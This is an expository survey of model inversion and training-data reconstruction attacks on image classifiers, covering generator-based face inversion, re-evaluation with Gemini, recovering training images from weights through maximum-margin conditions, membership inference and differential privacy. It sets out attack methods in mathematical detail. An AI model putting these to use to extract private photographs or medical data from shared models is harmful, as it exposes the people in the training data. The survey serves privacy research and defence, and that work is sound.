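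Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, extended the idea to face recognition, where each class is one person. An attacker who knows a person's name uses activation maximisation to find an image that the classifier confidently assigns to that person. Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable faces, and reported that a service could prevent such attacks with little drawback by rounding the confidence values it returns. Rounding doesn't help against an attacker who has the weights and can compute the gradients directly.

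The attack relies on the images in a class looking alike. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) stress in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* that the resulting face is not a training image, although it may resemble any photograph of the person. On CIFAR-10, where a class contains many different birds or trucks, the same attack produces unrecognisable pictures.

It also worked poorly on neural networks until attackers added an image generator. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) introduced this kind of attack, noting that earlier attempts had failed to give convincing results even on simple networks. The attacker trains a generator $G$ on public photographs of other people, then searches for the generator input $w$ that minimises

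$$-\log P_y(G(w)) + \lambda L_{\text{prior}}(w)$$

where $P_y$ is the classifier's probability for the target person and the second term keeps the face realistic. Later attacks improved the generator and the loss, and several reported success rates above 90%.

### Does the face belong to the right person?

Those success rates depend on the model used for evaluation. Researchers usually train a second classifier on the same private photographs, with a different architecture, and count the attack as successful if this classifier's output matches the intended person. The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) treats higher accuracy on this test as greater exposure of private data.

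Other common measures also depend on the second classifier. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) uses the second classifier's activations to measure how far a generated face is from the nearest private photograph. It also rates realism only for the faces that the second classifier has accepted.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0, a general model that handles images and text. They showed it a generated face next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same person. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini answered "yes" for 94% of those that matched and 4% of those that didn't. They then re-scored 27 attack set-ups, using datasets including FaceScrub and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), FFHQ (photographs of other people) and MetFaces (faces from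 works of art).

| Attack | Private images | Generator's images | Success according to second classifier | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PPA | Dog breeds | Animal faces | 82.0% | 74.6% |

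The MetFaces result of 1.6% is below the rate at which Gemini mistakes one real person for another, so that attack probably recovered no likenesses. With PLG-MI, changing only the generator's training images raised the success rate from 48.5% to 73.7%, so part of the success came from the generator and not from the classifier under attack. The dog pictures lost the least, perhaps because a breed is a class trait that a generator of animal faces can draw easily.

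A further test explains why the second classifier accepts so many faces that don't look like the intended person. Ho and colleagues gave it PPA faces labelled as not showing that person, and it still classified 89% of them as the person. When they gave it photographs of unrelated people, each paired with a random target, it classified them as the target less than 1% of the time. They conclude that many of the generated faces contain adversarial features, which are patterns that push both classifiers' outputs towards the target without making the face look like the person.

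Gemini can be wrong too, especially about generated faces. Ho and colleagues tested its error rates on real photographs, but they report that its answers agree well with human judgements, and small errors couldn't explain a fall from 91% to 28%. The old scores are still informative because both classifiers learned from the same private photographs, so a pattern that influences both probably reflects something in those photographs. A rejected face is therefore a poor likeness but possibly a fair class estimate. Akhtar and Jalwana's scores for their pictures have the same limitation, since they also came from classifiers trained on the same data.

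### Recovering training images from the weights

Haim and colleagues recovered actual training images using the gradient with respect to the *weights*, which they compared with the weights themselves. Gradient averaging and model inversion both use the gradient with respect to the *input* instead.

Their networks have a single output, $\Phi(\theta; x)$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Here θ stands for all the weights, and the label $y_i$ of training image $x_i$ is 1 or −1. Many settings of the weights classify the training images correctly, but training doesn't pick among them at random. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that the weights approach, in direction, a point satisfying the optimality conditions of this problem:

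$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every } i$$

In words, the weights should be as small as possible while every training image gets an output of at least 1 on the correct side. This is a maximum-margin problem, and its optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, include

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

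where $\lambda_i$ is zero unless the output for image $i$ is exactly 1 or −1. The weights are therefore a weighted sum of one gradient per training image, and only the images on the margin, those closest to the decision boundary, contribute. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the image itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of images, much as in the example with one image per class.

The theorem applies to ReLU networks with no skip connections and no biases after the first layer. It assumes the logistic loss, infinitesimally small training steps and a network that at some point classifies every training image correctly.

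The attack starts with random candidate images and random values of λ, and adjusts both to bring the sum as close as possible to the actual weights. Penalties discourage negative λs and impossible pixel values. Each weight gives one equation, and the attack can work because there can be more equations than unknowns. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, with about 4.07 million weights in total. The attack used 1,000 candidate images, twice the number of training images, which gave about 3.07 million unknowns.

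The network had learned to separate animals from vehicles using 500 images, and classified 77.6% of new images correctly. From its weights, Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of slightly noisy but unmistakable training images. They got similar results for a network that separates odd from even digits. Starting the first layer with very small weights improved the recovered images, and using more training data made recovery harder. Training for 10,000 passes instead of a million made little difference.

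Most of 40,000 model inversion attempts on the same networks converged to similar blurry pictures that probably represent the averages of each class. In a toy problem with 20 points on a circle, inversion found seven points and the new method found all 20. So a network's weights can contain individual training images even if a class picture made from the same network is blurry, and a blurry class estimate doesn't prove that a classifier is safe to share.

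### Larger problems

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the method to several classes by replacing the single output with the correct class's output minus the largest output among the other classes. They trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images and counted a reconstruction as good if its structural similarity to a training image was above 0.4. They got 40 good reconstructions from a network with two classes and 101 from one with ten, probably because more images lie near a boundary when there are more classes.

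They also found a simpler derivation for networks trained with weight decay. Training stops changing the weights when the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel out, which happens when

$$\theta = -\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{WD}}} \sum_i \ell_i'\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

where $\lambda_{\text{WD}}$ is the strength of the penalty and $\ell_i'$ is the slope of the loss for example $i$ with respect to the output. The weights are again a sum of gradients at the training examples, without any theorem about margins. With weight decay, Buzaglo and colleagues recovered images from a convolutional network, and they also succeeded with a network trained on 5,000 images.

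These networks were less accurate than ones people would normally use. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) studied a more realistic case in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, where a large public network turns each photograph into 768 numbers and a small network learns to classify these. A hospital with few scans might well train a classifier this way. With only 100 training photographs, most of their classifiers were over 95% accurate on new ones. Oz and colleagues first recovered the sets of 768 numbers from the small network's weights, then searched for images that would produce them. Many of the results clearly resembled training photographs of animals, plants or food.

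The attack worked poorly on linear classifiers and did much worse without weight decay. For CLIP, Oz and colleagues used an image generator for the second step, and its pictures often showed the right kind of object even when the reconstruction was poor. Such a picture shows a trait of the class but can easily be mistaken for a leaked photograph.

According to *ImpMIA* (2025), attacks of this kind have worked only on training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly on simple networks. A likely reason is that a network's weights provide too few equations to solve for every pixel in a larger training set. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, enough equations for roughly 900 images of 224 by 224 pixels, but it was trained on 1.2 million images. An attacker would need a lot of outside knowledge about images to make up the difference.

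*Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) shows that, for classifiers that score an input by its similarity to each training example, the outputs can be enough to reconstruct the training data without the weights.

### Other training sets that fit the weights

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that other training sets can satisfy the equations equally well. Suppose two training images in a two-layer ReLU network have the same label and activate the same hidden units. As long as those units stay active, the gradient with respect to the weights is a linear function of the image plus a constant. One blended image can therefore replace both:

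$$\lambda_1 \nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta; x_1) + \lambda_2 \nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta; x_2) = (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)\, \nabla_\theta\Phi\!\left(\theta;\ \frac{\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}\right)$$

If two such examples are at 2 and 4 with equal λs, a single example at 3 also satisfies the equations. One image can also be split into two that lie on either side of it. If the training images don't vary in some direction, the two new images can be any distance apart in that direction. In MNIST, for example, a corner pixel may be black in every image. One of the new images could then have a value of 1,000 there and the other −1,000, and the equations would still hold.

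Refael and colleagues recognise that an attacker who knows that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 would reject that solution immediately, but they claim that the equations alone don't identify the training data. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images after shifting every pixel value by a constant that the attacker didn't know. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague characteristics of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 they failed entirely. The results looked like averages of several training images, as the blending argument predicts.

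In another experiment, Refael and colleagues placed 500 artificial examples on a sphere and started the attack at various distances from it. The reconstructions got worse the farther away the attack started, although the equations fitted about equally well in every run, with a remaining error between 330 and 332. The proof that alternatives can be any distance away assumes an error of zero, though they also prove weaker results for approximate solutions. The experiment therefore shows that the starting point matters, but not that the attack found one of the exact alternatives.

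Refael and colleagues also argue that longer training protects the data, because a network closer to the ideal solution leaves more room for alternative reconstructions, but the experiments with realistic starting points suggest otherwise. Oz and colleagues found that the number of good reconstructions rose during training but levelled off well before accuracy on new images stopped improving.

Other kinds of networks allow fewer alternatives. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose hidden units raise their input to a power. With a power of one, the equations determine only a weighted sum of the training examples, and with a power of two, only the weighted sum of the products of pixel pairs. With a power of three or more, they almost always determine the individual examples on the margin, provided that these examples are linearly independent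 and have length 1, and that the network is wide enough. For a power of three, the proof requires at least $d(d+1)/2$ hidden units for images with $d$ pixel values, which is about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that training data can be approximately recovered from the initial and final weights of a sufficiently wide network in which only the last layer learns. For networks in which every layer learns, the paper proposes using the change in the first layer's weights to estimate the directions in which the training images vary, and limiting the search to those directions. This would exclude solutions such as the one with the impossible corner pixels, but not blends of real images.

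An attacker also has to recognise which reconstructions are accurate. Haim and colleagues picked out their best ones by comparing about 100,000 candidates with the real training images, which an attacker doesn't have. Oz and colleagues found that good candidates from many runs tend to cluster, so they grouped 25,000 candidates and turned only the averages of the 45 largest groups into pictures. Many of these resembled training photographs. An attacker still couldn't be certain which pictures were accurate, but that may not reassure a patient whose scan is among the 45. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* rejects as overly optimistic a similar defence of published statistics, which is that attackers can't tell which reconstructed records are accurate.

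### When is an inference a leak?

In some of these attacks, the attacker may be learning a medical fact from the model and applying it to a person, rather than exposing training data. If warfarin doses depend on certain genes, any accurate dosing model will let someone work backwards from a dose to the genes. The inference works for patients whose records were never in the training data, and it would still work if any one patient had refused to take part.

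The harm to the patient may be the same either way, but the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Deleting a patient's record would prevent a leak of that record but do nothing about a general relationship between genes and doses. One can separate the two by repeating an attack on similar people outside the training data. If the attack succeeds more often on people in the training data, the difference measures what the model reveals about them in particular. For a class estimate, one could check whether it is closer to the training images than to new images of the same class.

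Membership inference makes this comparison for single records. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defines it as a problem in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Confirming that it was can be damaging in itself if, say, every patient in the data has the same disease. *ImpMIA* uses the maximum-margin equations to check which records in a pool of candidates best explain the weights, so it doesn't have to reconstruct an image from scratch.

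Differential privacy builds the same comparison into training. It requires random noise, usually in the training procedure, and limits how much any one record can affect the result. Let $M(D)$ be the classifier trained on data $D$, and let $D'$ differ from $D$ in one record. For every set $A$ of possible classifiers, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in A]$$

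A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data. After seeing the classifier, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% sure if ε is 1, and 99.97% sure if ε is 8. With a small ε, nobody could reliably reconstruct an unusual scan from the weights, because training without that scan would likely produce almost the same classifier.

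Differential privacy doesn't hide class traits or shortcuts, because these don't depend on any single record. It also doesn't hide facts about the data set as a whole. *WARP* (2026) estimates from a language model's weights how much of its training text came from each of several domains, with an average error of 0.046 for one model. A company that considers this mixture a trade secret can't rely on differential privacy to protect it.

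In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy could prevent the attack, but only with so much noise that the recommended doses became dangerous. "We couldn't strike a balance," Fredrikson told the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery. One would expect this if the attacker and the doctor rely on the same relationship between genes and doses, since the noise hides it from both.

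Face recognition has a similar conflict. If a person has 50 photographs in the training data, a guarantee for each photograph with ε = 0.1 allows a factor of only about 1.1, but for all 50 together the factor can reach $e^5$, or about 148. The guarantee could therefore hold for every photograph while the classifier still reveals the face. To protect the person, the guarantee would have to make the classifier nearly the same if all 50 were removed, but then the classifier couldn't reliably recognise that person.
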